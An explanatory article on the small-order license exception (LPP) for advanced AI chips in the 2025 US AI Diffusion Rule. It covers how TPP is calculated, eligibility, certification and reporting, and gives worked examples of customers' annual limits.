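# The small-order exception for AI chips in the January 2025 US diffusion rule (License Exception Low Processing Performance)

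## The January 2025 rule and how it measured computing power

License Exception Low Processing Performance was a provision of the US export regulations that let exporters send small quantities of advanced AI chips to most of the world without applying for a license. Each calendar year, a customer could receive about as much computing power as 1,700 Nvidia H100s provide (the H100 is a data-center chip used to train many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024). None of it counted against the total that the US government would license to the customer's country. The exception was part of the diffusion rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on commercial goods with military uses. It does not enforce the diffusion rule and has now formally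 repealed it, according to Gayed (2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

An export license is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter files an application describing the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and officials decide whether to approve it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for their export, reexport and in-country transfer, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

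A license exception lets an exporter send a shipment without waiting for a government decision, as long as the shipment meets the conditions in the regulations. The exporter bears the risk of misreading those conditions.

The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it.

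### A license requirement for the whole world

BIS first required licenses for advanced AI chips in October 2022, for shipments to China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it extended the requirement to a longer list of countries. It also required a license for sales to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery. Brazil, for example, was not on the list, so an exporter needed no license to sell a Brazilian-owned company any number of H100s.

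The diffusion rule ended that by requiring a license to send a chip above the control threshold to any end user in any country. The requirement also covered chips made abroad with US technology or software, which matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan.

BIS required a license everywhere but relaxed the requirement to varying degrees, depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, used the informal names Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 for the resulting groups of countries.

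| Group | Members | How BIS treated orders too large for the small-order exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 | The United States and Canada; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland; in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand | A separate exception covered companies based in the group, if the buyer certified certain things; BIS presumed approval of any other application |
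| Tier 2 | Every country outside the other two groups | BIS presumed approval until the country reached its cap, then refused |
| Tier 3 | Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | BIS presumed denial, whatever the quantity |

BIS said it chose the Tier 1 countries because their governments had measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. Tier 2 included most of the world, including close US partners such as Poland, Israel, Switzerland, India and Singapore. The small-order exception mattered most for this group.

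A Tier 2 buyer that wanted more than the exception allowed needed a license, and the licensed chips counted toward its country's cap. Each country's cap was 790,000,000 units of computing power for 2025 through 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would approve applications within the cap unless it found a reason not to, and its policy was to deny those beyond it. A government that gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could get its country's cap raised to as much as double.

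The cap limited the stock of chips in the country, so chips stopped counting if they later failed, went missing or were resold abroad. Chips shipped before 2025 never counted. Every application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract showing the actual volume, presumably to keep speculative requests from using up a country's room under the cap.

Large data-center operators could avoid the cap by applying to become validated end users. BIS and other agencies vetted them in advance, and those approved could then receive chips without a license for each order, under security conditions. A company based in Tier 1 could become a "universal" validated end user and build data centers across Tiers 1 and 2. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep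 at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Any company based outside Tier 3 could instead apply for "national" status, one country at a time, with an allocation that grew from the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

These allocations were separate from the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of an imaginary company, ABC. Chips that ABC receives under license count against its host country's cap until it becomes a national validated end user. After that, ABC has its own allocation, and its new chips no longer count against the cap.

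Small orders did not count toward a country's cap either, as BIS stated in the press release that introduced the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). A university in a country that had used up its cap could still buy a few hundred chips.

### Total processing performance

The unit in all these allowances is total processing performance (TPP). BIS already used it to decide which individual chips to control. In the diffusion rule it also added TPP up across orders, companies and countries. The formula is:

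TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), and most of a neural network's computation consists of these operations. By convention, chipmakers count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 to match the TOPS or FLOPS figure on a datasheet. For a chip with several processing units, the exporter adds up the figures for each unit.

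Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies; if they differ in size, the longer one counts. Chips can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying each rate by its bit length makes the rates comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800 TPP.

Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a "sparse" matrix, and manufacturers often print the resulting higher speed on the datasheet. BIS counts the speed for dense matrices, with no skipping, so an exporter has to use that figure instead. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

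NVIDIA's datasheet lists a starred figure of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, the faster of the two versions listed. According to a footnote in another edition of the datasheet, NVIDIA (2024), the star means that the figure assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high, or about 989 trillion. That number already includes the factor of 2, so multiplying it by the bit length gives the chip's TPP: 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

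The 8-bit figure gives the same result (3,958 halved, times 8). The 64-bit figure, 67 trillion operations per second, gives only about 4,300 TPP. Because the highest value counts, each H100 is still counted as 15,800 TPP even if a laboratory buys it for 64-bit physics simulations.

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The requirement also applied to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with the more advanced manufacturing processes. This second test covered small, fast chips that a buyer could combine to get the computing power of a large one. The requirement did not apply to chips below 4,800 TPP that were neither designed nor marketed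 for data centers, including many gaming cards.

BIS set the limit in TPP because its concern was the capability of AI models, and it treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a reasonable proxy for that capability. A count of chips is a poor guide to computation, even among chips sold as the "H100". The PCIe version, by the same arithmetic, comes to about 12,100 TPP, so the exception's annual limit of 26,900,000 TPP would have covered about 2,200 of those, compared with 1,700 of the SXM version. A limit of 1,700 chips would also have allowed more computing power with every new generation of hardware, whereas under a TPP limit a chip three times as fast used up three times as much of the allowance.

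TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance. How much of that peak a cluster reaches in practice depends a good deal on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another. BIS knew this, and it asked exporters to report memory bandwidth under a different exception in the same rule, for notified shipments to arms-embargoed countries. It left bandwidth out of the small-order limit, which made the limit easy to calculate from a datasheet, but two orders with the same TPP could differ in how useful they were for training.

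### Why BIS left small orders alone

Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of chips that work together for months. BIS therefore reasoned that it could influence where such models were trained by controlling large clusters, and that officials did not need to review orders too small to matter to a cluster of that size. It described the quantities allowed under the exception as "well below" what is needed to train the most advanced models, and said that sales unrelated to such training could "continue unimpeded".

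A rough calculation shows how far below. The rule also controlled the weights of closed AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training) if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, a level that Perkins Coie put at roughly double the training of the most advanced models then in existence. At their theoretical 16-bit peak, 1,700 H100s perform about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. They would need nearly two years to reach 10^26. Training runs often achieve something like 40 percent of the peak, and at that rate the job would take between four and five years. (With 8-bit arithmetic the times would be about half as long.)

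The limit can also be compared with the allocations for national validated end users, which BIS set at the size of cluster it thought would be about twelve months behind the frontier. One customer's annual limit under the exception was 4 percent of that allocation in early 2025 and half a percent in 2027. "Well below" seems a fair description of one customer's purchases in one year. It is less clearly fair for purchases over several years, or for those of several customers who pool their chips.

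BIS also removed some of the chips from an older exception for shipments of low dollar value, so that exporters could not use it to avoid the volume limits, certifications and reports that came with the new exceptions.

BIS had reasoned differently about China. Its earlier controls rested on a finding that military and intelligence services in certain countries could use even small quantities of advanced chips for weapons modeling, military decision-making and surveillance. Because even small orders raised this concern, BIS excluded Tier 3 countries and companies based in them from the small-order exception. At the time, it also presumed denial of their license applications at any volume. In January 2026, it moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

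Both lines of reasoning apply to a small order that goes to a Tier 2 country and then on to China. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips. A few hundred H100s that ended up with the Chinese military would be far too few to train a frontier model, but by BIS's earlier finding they would still do harm. The small size of an order was therefore not enough to justify exempting it. BIS also needed some confidence that the chips would stay with the buyer, and for that it relied on the conditions it attached to the exception.

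## Using the exception: eligibility, certification and reports

Under the low-performance exception (LPP), exporters decided for themselves whether an order qualified. Anyone who uses a license exception thereby certifies that they have met its conditions, so an exporter who mistakenly shipped an order that did not qualify had exported without a license.

Most of the conditions were in section 740.29 of the export regulations, and others were in section 740.2, which restricts all license exceptions. BIS also published a preamble explaining the diffusion rule, and on several points BIS was stricter in the preamble than in section 740.29. The regulation prevails if the two conflict, but the preamble shows how BIS is likely to read its own text.

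### Whether an order qualified

The exporter first needed the product's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for its entry on the control list. The online text of section 740.29, *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists the eligible codes. The main ones were 3A090.a, for the chips, and 4A090.a, for boards, servers and other computers that contain them. The others were "z" paragraphs, which BIS uses for products that already had an entry for another reason and also meet the thresholds for AI chips. All of these codes covered hardware, so an exporter of controlled software or technical know-how for the chips needed some other authorization.

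The list of eligible codes omits 5A002.z, which covers encryption hardware that also meets the AI-chip thresholds. BIS required a license for these products worldwide and named them in both the customer's statement and the rule for adding up a customer's purchases, but it did not make them eligible for the exception. The omission was probably a mistake, but an exporter could not safely ignore it and would have had to use another exception or apply for a license.

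Exporters of chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers had an easier option, License Exception Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). BIS had previously limited ACA to certain countries, but the diffusion rule opened it to all buyers outside Tier 3. ACA had no annual limit, so a dealer in powerful gaming cards had no reason to use LPP. Exporters could not export H100s under ACA.

The destination also had to be outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the regulations' name for the arms-embargoed countries. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security notice to people who file export declarations, describes the eligible countries the same way.

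Section 740.2 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *License Exceptions* complicates eligibility for LPP. It bars exporters from using a license exception to send advanced AI chips to countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, unless the exception is on a short list. Countries that are also in certain groups of close partners, such as Israel, are exempt from the bar. D:1 and D:4 include many Tier 2 countries, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. BIS revised the short list in the diffusion rule to account for the rule's new exceptions, but it left LPP off. Read literally, the regulations did not let an exporter use LPP to send even one H100 to a Saudi university.

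BIS probably did not intend this. It described LPP in the preamble as available everywhere outside D:5 and Macau, and set up the exception's filing code to match. The law firm Covington also described the exception as open to Tier 2 in general, as did another law firm, Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

Under the literal reading, the exception would also have had no use in its first months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies on its question-and-answer page that they could use the new exceptions immediately, while the worldwide license requirement did not bind them until 15 May 2025. Until then, exporters needed a license for a Tier 2 country only if it was in D:1 or D:4. However, BIS had not corrected section 740.2 by December 2025, so for a customer in one of those countries, it was safer to ask BIS or apply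 for a license.

The exporter then had to check who owned the customer. For this exception, BIS defined the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent entity that owns the chips, and that parent could not be headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore could not receive chips under LPP.

BIS did not prescribe how to identify the parent company, which could be the hardest part of using the exception for some foreign customers. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises exporters to analyze beneficial ownership across their customer base. Its advice appears in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), which concerns later guidance that kept the license requirement in force for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

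If the customer belonged to a Tier 3 company, the exporter could use License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), but only for chips not aimed at data centers. For other chips, the exporter had to apply for a license, and BIS reviewed those applications under a presumption of denial.

Customers both located and headquartered in Tier 1 could use LPP, but they would rarely have wanted to, because License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let them buy without an annual limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) says this left "effectively no export restrictions" for those destinations. LPP was more useful when only the customer's location or only its headquarters was in Tier 1. AIA did not cover chips for a German company's laboratory in Switzerland or a Swiss company's laboratory in Germany,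 but both could buy under LPP.

Part 744 of the regulations restricts exports for particular end uses, such as nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and to particular end users, including military-intelligence bodies and the organizations on the Entity List, a US government blacklist. LPP did not override these restrictions, so if an export fell under one of them, the exporter had to apply for a license. Section 740.2 also rules out every license exception when a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, which names organizations whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm.

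LPP did not prohibit buyers from training AI models on their chips or renting the chips out over the internet. AIA was stricter, requiring buyers to promise not to rent their chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for training models above the rule's 10^26-operation threshold. Section 740.29 does not make LPP conditional on buyers not renting AI computing power to users from Tier 3. Gibson Dunn described the framework as imposing that condition on exceptions for buyers in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, which is a fair description of AIA but not of LPP.

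### Direct sales, distributors and in-country transfers

Finally, the chips had to go "directly to a single ultimate consignee". The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble, and again in the notice to filers, that the exception was not available for exports or reexports made through distributors. The word "distributor" does not appear in section 740.29, but the section does mention intermediate consignees. The annual limit applied even if a customer's shipments passed through more than one of them.

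The best reading seems to be that an intermediate consignee only handles the goods on the way, as a freight forwarder does, while a distributor buys and resells them. On that reading, these statements are compatible. But BIS could have barred distributors explicitly, as it had about six weeks earlier in an exception for high-bandwidth memory, which excludes distributors by name and most intermediate consignees.

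How much this mattered depended on the distributor's location. If a distributor in Chile imported H100s and sold them to a Chilean hospital, the sale to the hospital would be an in-country transfer, which section 740.29 expressly excluded from LPP.

A harder case is a distributor in the United States that buys servers from the manufacturer and ships them straight to the hospital. Under the regulation, the distributor is the exporter, and the servers go directly to their owner. Under the preamble, this could still be an export made through a distributor. BIS did not resolve the question, which would have come up often because universities and hospitals frequently buy servers from resellers.

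The ban on in-country transfers was unusual, because an exception that allows reexports normally allows in-country transfers on the same terms. Under LPP, a customer that wanted to sell or donate its chips to another organization in the same country needed separate permission.

A change of end use within a country also counts as an in-country transfer, but the exception did not require anyone to record the original use. If a hospital bought chips for medical imaging and later rented them to an AI company, it may have needed a license, but the LPP paperwork would not have shown the change.

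A company that wanted to keep stock abroad could use License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which covered private companies that developed or produced the chips, or stored them before sending them to the final user. The Chilean distributor could have filled its warehouse under ACM, but it would still have needed a license to sell from the warehouse to the hospital.

### The alternatives

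An order that failed one of these tests might still qualify for another route. The main routes for buyers outside Tier 3 were as follows.

| Route | Whom or what it covered | Limit on quantity | Main paperwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIA | Buyers located and based in Tier 1 | None | A one-time statement from the buyer, which went to BIS only if purchases came to 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s) |
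| ACM | Private companies developing, producing or storing the chips | None | Records of the chips entering and leaving each facility, updated at least every six months |
| ACA | Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | None | No advance notice to BIS |
| License | Orders that fit no exception | The country cap, for most Tier 2 buyers | An application with a purchase order and TPP figures |
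| Validated end user | Data-center operators that had passed BIS's vetting | A separate allocation | A long application, security commitments and reports twice a year |

BIS soon narrowed AIA and ACM slightly, in a second rule that took effect on 16 January 2025. Covington reported that chips sold on their own now qualified for these exceptions only if BIS had approved their designer or the designer met certain interim conditions. BIS did not add this condition to LPP.

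For most Tier 2 customers, the practical choice was between LPP and a license. Validated status made sense for companies building large data centers, but the application was too much work for a buyer that wanted only a few racks. An applicant for "national" status, for example, had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and explain how it could verify that the chips had not left the country, such as by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

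An older exception, License Exception Shipments of Limited Value (LVS), applies when an order's value is below a dollar limit in the product's entry on the control list. Some AI chips, classified under code 3A001.z, had such a limit. If BIS had kept that limit, exporters could have sent small orders of these chips under LVS to many of the countries that the new license requirement covered. Those chips would not have counted toward the customer's LPP total, which included only what the customer received under LPP.

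Any one order would presumably have contained few chips, given their price. But LVS is based on dollar value rather than computing power, so it did not fit a system meant to add up TPP, and BIS removed all 3A001.z products from it. Another older exception, GBS, stopped applying to the most powerful chips in that category without any specific amendment, because it is available only for products that BIS controls purely for national security reasons, and the legal basis for the new worldwide requirement was "regional stability".

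### The customer's statement

Before using LPP, the exporter had to obtain a signed statement from the ultimate consignee. BIS supplied the wording, with blanks to fill in. It had four parts:

- The customer, by name, was aware that the goods, with a general description and their ECCN, would be shipped under LPP.
- It agreed not to export, reexport or transfer them to any use or user prohibited under Part 744.
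- It certified that it had not received a cumulative total of 26,900,000 TPP under LPP in that calendar year.
- People with authority to sign for the customer gave their names, titles and signatures, and the date.

The third part did not cover the order being placed. A customer that had already received 26,000,000 TPP could truthfully sign the statement and then order another 10,000,000. That order would have broken the annual limit, which applied whatever the customer had signed, but the exporter would not have learned this from the statement. In the preamble, BIS described a fuller certification in which the customer also confirmed that the present order would not take it over the limit, but that confirmation is not in the regulation. A sensible exporter would have added it and asked the customer for its running total.

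The LPP promise about onward transfers was narrower than the AIA one. An AIA buyer agreed not to pass its chips to any entity located or based outside Tier 1 without permission from BIS, while an LPP buyer promised only to avoid the uses and users in Part 744. The license requirement still applied to the LPP buyer's reexports and in-country transfers, but a customer who knew the rules only from this form could easily have thought it was free to resell to everyone else.

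The rule is also not entirely clear about who had to sign the statement. BIS described the ultimate consignee as the entity that owns the chips in the preamble, but as the ultimate parent in the regulation. If a Polish subsidiary of a Swiss group bought and owned the chips, the statement had to come from the parent in Switzerland under the regulation's definition. The parent was better placed to know what other parts of the group had bought.

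BIS let AIA buyers rely on one signed statement for later orders, but made no such provision for LPP. The LPP certification covered purchases so far that year, so it went out of date with the next delivery. The exporter therefore seems to have needed a new one for each transaction.

In its statement, the customer did not have to give the location of its headquarters or name its parent company, although eligibility depended on both. It did not have to explain what the chips were for, where it would install them, who would operate them or whether outsiders would have access. It also did not have to describe any physical security or agree to inspections. BIS received only this statement, but the exporter was still responsible for checking the headquarters and the Part 744 restrictions, and would have wanted evidence on file in case BIS asked.

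### Reports, notices and filings

The exporter had to email BIS a copy of the signed statement within 30 days of the export or reexport. For most orders, this was the only report specific to the exception, and BIS could receive it after the chips had been delivered.

Larger shipments required advance notice. Section 740.29 applied this requirement to "any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000". Read literally, that covers only a shipment of exactly 3,200,000 TPP, which no number of H100s would produce, since 202 of them total 3,196,448 TPP and 203 total 3,212,272. In the preamble, BIS wrote "more than 3,200,000", which must be close to what it meant. If the section was meant to cover shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, it differs from the preamble only for a shipment of exactly that amount, and an exporter could avoid the problem by sending a notice in that case too.

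The notice was not a request for approval. BIS did not have to reply, and it set no waiting period, so an exporter could have sent the email in the morning and shipped in the afternoon. It also did not specify what the notice should contain, beyond the subject line "LPP Shipment". (The copy of the statement that followed an export had the same subject line, which cannot have helped whoever sorted the inbox.)

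NAC, by contrast, required an exporter to submit a form through BIS's licensing system at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The exporter had to supply the chips' TPP and memory bandwidth, and the size and users of any cluster they would join. Several agencies then reviewed the case.

Section 740.2 lets BIS suspend or revoke a license exception such as LPP without notice, stop a shipment at any stage, and order goods already on their way to be returned or unloaded. Advance notice from the exporter gave officials a chance to use these powers, but only if it was sent early enough for them to read it and look into the customer.

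The customer's only reporting duty was to email BIS as soon as it received the shipment that brought its total for the year to the full 26,900,000 TPP. BIS would have learned from these notices which customers had used up their allowance, but not which had come close. Since chips come in whole units, a customer could stop just short of the limit and have nothing to report.

Exporters shipping goods from the United States also had to enter the right license code in the Automated Export System, the government's database of export declarations. The code for LPP was C75, and the system returned an error if a filer used it with an ineligible ECCN or a country in the prohibited group. This was the only automatic check in the process. It could catch a shipment to Russia but could not identify a Chinese parent company or add up a customer's purchases. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan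 to a customer in Malaysia would not have been in the system, because it was not shipped from the United States.

Exporters had to keep records as well, as they do for every license exception. The usual period is five years.

### Comparison with a license application

Estimates in the rule's paperwork section do not suggest that the exception saved much form-filling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that a submission through its licensing system takes 29.6 minutes and a license-exception submission takes an hour and a half on average. These figures cover exports of all kinds and are a poor guide to AI chips in particular, since tracing a customer's ownership could take far longer.

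A license application for AI chips had to include a purchase order, so the customer had to commit to the purchase before knowing whether BIS would approve it, although the parties could make the order conditional on approval. The exporter also had to state the total TPP of each product and file a separate application for each country with a cap. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on the purchase order, and the license would normally last one year. An exporter using LPP did not have to send BIS a purchase order, but did have to calculate the TPP to know whether the order fit within the limit and whether it required advance notice.

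The greater advantage of LPP was that an exporter with an eligible order could ship as soon as it had the customer's statement and had sent any advance notice. But the exporter had no official decision to protect it, only its own analysis and a signed form.

### An order for 256 H100s

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and on 2 June 2025 a private university in Brazil asked a US server manufacturer for 256 H100s, in 32 servers of eight chips each. The university has no parent organization and had already received 64 H100s under LPP from another supplier that year.

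The manufacturer classifies the servers under 4A090.a, which is an eligible code. Each chip counts as 15,824 TPP, so the order comes to 4,050,944 TPP. The earlier purchase adds 1,012,736, for a total of 5,063,680, which is less than a fifth of the annual limit.

Brazil is not in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, so the problem with section 740.2 does not arise. If the university were in Saudi Arabia, the manufacturer would have to stop here and write to BIS or apply for a license. AIA is unavailable because Brazil is in Tier 2, ACA because the H100 is a data-center chip, and ACM because the university will use the servers rather than make or store them.

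The manufacturer checks the university's legal registration and governing body and finds no connection to a Tier 3 owner. It then compares the names of the university, the freight forwarder and the other parties with the Entity List and the Unverified List, and asks what the servers are for. The university says its researchers will use them for climate modeling and for training Portuguese language models, neither of which is a prohibited use. The manufacturer keeps a record of the answer, although BIS will not receive it.

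The university normally buys its computers through a reseller in São Paulo, which would buy and import the servers, then resell them to the university in local currency. LPP would not cover the resale because it would be an in-country transfer.

The manufacturer therefore offers to sell directly to the university and to pay the reseller only for installation. A freight forwarder will handle the shipment as an intermediate consignee. This arrangement fits the regulation and seems to fit the preamble too. If the university's purchasing rules did not allow it to buy directly from a foreign supplier, the manufacturer would need a license, and the 256 chips would use about half a percent of Brazil's country cap.

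The university's rector signs the statement on 16 June. The manufacturer has added two sentences to BIS's wording, one giving the 1,012,736 TPP the university has already received and one confirming that this order will not take it over the limit.

All 32 servers will travel together, so the shipment is above the advance-notice threshold, and the manufacturer emails BIS on 20 June. The email gives the university's name, the delivery address, the number of chips and the TPP, although BIS had not specifically asked for any of these in a notice. BIS does not reply, and the manufacturer does not need a reply. If the manufacturer had sent the servers in two shipments of 128 chips, each would have come to 2,025,472 TPP and neither would have required a notice.

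The servers leave the United States on 1 July, with code C75 and ECCN 4A090.a on the export declaration. The manufacturer has 30 days from that date, not from delivery in Brazil, to send BIS a copy of the statement, so the deadline is 31 July. It sends the copy on 3 July. The university does not have to report to BIS because it is far below the annual limit.

The following spring, the university wants to give eight of the servers to a public hospital in the same city. LPP does not authorize that transfer, so the university needs a license, even though the hospital could have bought the same 64 chips directly from the manufacturer under the exception.

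## Counting orders against the annual limit

The annual limit of 26,900,000 TPP applied to all the eligible chips that a customer's ultimate parent company received under LPP in a calendar year, across all shipments and exporters. The total was easy to work out for the Brazilian university, which had no parent company and had made only one earlier purchase, but exporters had more to find out about other customers.

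Chips below the worldwide control threshold did not count toward the annual limit, which covered only the eligible codes. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) makes the same point about the country cap and gives the example of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Chips that arrived under a license probably did not count either, because the paragraph that sets the limit covers only exports "under this license exception", and the customer's statement has the same restriction. A company with a license for 3,000 H100s could therefore, it seems, have received a full year's allowance under LPP as well. The uncertainty comes from the definition of cumulative TPP in section 740.29, which refers to "all shipments from all exporters and reexporters" in the year without limiting them to LPP shipments. Taken alone, that definition would include licensed chips.

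### Three examples

These examples assume that BIS was enforcing the rule and that every chip is an H100 with a TPP of 15,824.

A Polish software company buys 900 H100s from a US manufacturer in March and asks a Taiwanese manufacturer for another 800 in September. The first order comes to 14,241,600 TPP and the second to 12,659,200. The total of 26,900,800 is 800 TPP over the limit, or about a twentieth of a chip, so the Taiwanese manufacturer can ship only 799. BIS presumably started from 1,700 H100s and rounded down, which reduced each customer's allowance by one chip. If the manufacturer ships all 800 anyway, section 740.29 does not make clear whether it has exported one chip without authorization or the whole shipment.

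The Taiwanese manufacturer can learn about the March order only by asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security set up a web page to show how much of each country's cap remained, but the rule did not provide for a similar page on individual customers.

Orders from subsidiaries of the same parent count toward a single annual limit, even if the subsidiaries are in different countries or use different suppliers. For example, a Brazilian mining group owns one company in Chile and another in Peru. The Chilean company receives 1,000 H100s in May, and the Peruvian company orders 800 in October. Either order alone would fit within the limit, but together they come to 28,483,200 TPP, so the Peruvian company can receive only 699. If the two companies had unrelated owners, each could have received 1,699.

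This result depends on the regulation's definition of the consignee as the ultimate parent. Under the owner-based definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble, the Chilean and Peruvian companies would each have a separate limit if each owned its servers. The agency's notice to export filers differs from both, describing the limit as "per end user". Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) follows the regulation and applies the limit to the parent. A group that relied on the preamble could have exceeded its limit without realizing it.

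Section 740.29 has no rule for counting chips for a joint venture that two groups own equally, or for a company that receives chips in March and gets a new parent in June.

A Mexican bank receives 1,600 H100s on 10 December 2025 and another 1,600 on 12 January 2026. Each delivery totals 25,318,400 TPP. Both fit within the annual limit because they fall in different calendar years, so the bank receives 3,200 chips within five weeks. A limit on any twelve-month period would prevent this. However, the bank cannot carry forward its unused 2025 allowance.

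If the first shipment leaves the factory on 22 December and arrives on 5 January, the answer depends on which date counts. The paragraph that sets the limit counts exports *made* in a calendar year, which puts the shipment in 2025, but the definition of cumulative TPP counts chips *received* in a calendar year, which puts it in 2026. If the arrival date counts, the bank's total for 2026 would be 50,636,800 TPP, nearly twice the limit. BIS did not say which date governs, though the purchase order date is irrelevant on either reading. A cautious exporter would have calculated the total both ways and, if the results differed, made sure that the first shipment arrived before the new year.

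### Chips that one company owned and another operated

Under Section 740.29, chips counted against the owner's limit, except that an owner headquartered in a Tier 1 country could instead apply them "toward the cumulative TPP limit of a different entity that will operate" them.

Suppose a US cloud company puts 1,000 H100s in a data center in Kenya, and a Kenyan telecommunications company operates them. Ordinarily, these chips would take up well over half of the US company's worldwide limit. Under the special provision, the US company could count them against the Kenyan company's limit and keep its own for other projects. With ten such partners, it could own almost 17,000 H100s under LPP without using any of its own limit. A cloud company headquartered in Tier 2 did not have this option.

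BIS did not explain in the preamble why it included the provision. It may have reasoned that the Kenyan company could have bought the chips itself, and that it would be odd to refuse them because a US company was the owner. On that view, the provision does not increase the computing power any one operator can have, although it greatly increases what a Tier 1 owner can have.

Under the one-sentence provision, the owner "may apply" its chips to the operator's limit, but the section does not require the owner to ask or tell the operator. The Kenyan company might try to buy its own chips and find that it had almost no allowance left. The customer's statement has no line for the operator's name or total, so an exporter would have needed to add one to know whose limit an order was using.

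BIS also did not define "operate". The operator could be the company that keeps the servers running, or a tenant that decides what to run on them. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS recognized that one company may own the chips in a data center while others own the building, guard it or use the computing power. For validated end users, it therefore required both the owner and the operator of the chips to have BIS approval, but LPP did not require approval for either.

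The better reading is that a "different entity" cannot be the owner's own subsidiary. A subsidiary's chips count toward its parent's total, so the subsidiary has no separate limit for the parent to use. If subsidiaries qualified, a Tier 1 group could set up ten operating companies and claim ten extra limits, and the parent-company total would do little to limit such groups.

A similar argument applies to operators owned by Chinese companies. Section 740.29 excludes *consignees* headquartered in Tier 3 and does not mention operators. But a company that cannot receive anything under LPP presumably has no LPP limit, so the chips' owner could not count them against the operator's limit. This leaves open whether the owner could count the chips against its own limit and let the Chinese-owned company operate them.

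### How many chips fit within the limit

The table shows how many of each Nvidia data-center chip a customer could have received in a year. The figures use dense speeds, as BIS required, and the bit length that gives the highest TPP. The speeds for the A100 and for the B200 in a GB200 system match those in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the AI developer Anthropic sent to BIS.

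| Chip | Dense speed, in trillions of operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips within 26,900,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 5,388 |
| H100 (SXM) | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1,699 |
| H200 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 1,699 |
| B200, in an eight-chip server | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | 747 |
| B200, in a GB200 system | 2,500 at 16 bits | 40,000 | 672 |
| B300, in an eight-chip server | about 13,500 at 4 bits | about 54,000 | about 500 |
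| B300, in a GB300 system | about 15,000 at 4 bits | about 60,000 | about 450 |

The B200 and B300 each have two rows because Nvidia runs the same chip faster in its large liquid-cooled racks. The B300 came to market after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, so the B300 rows show only what the limit would have allowed.

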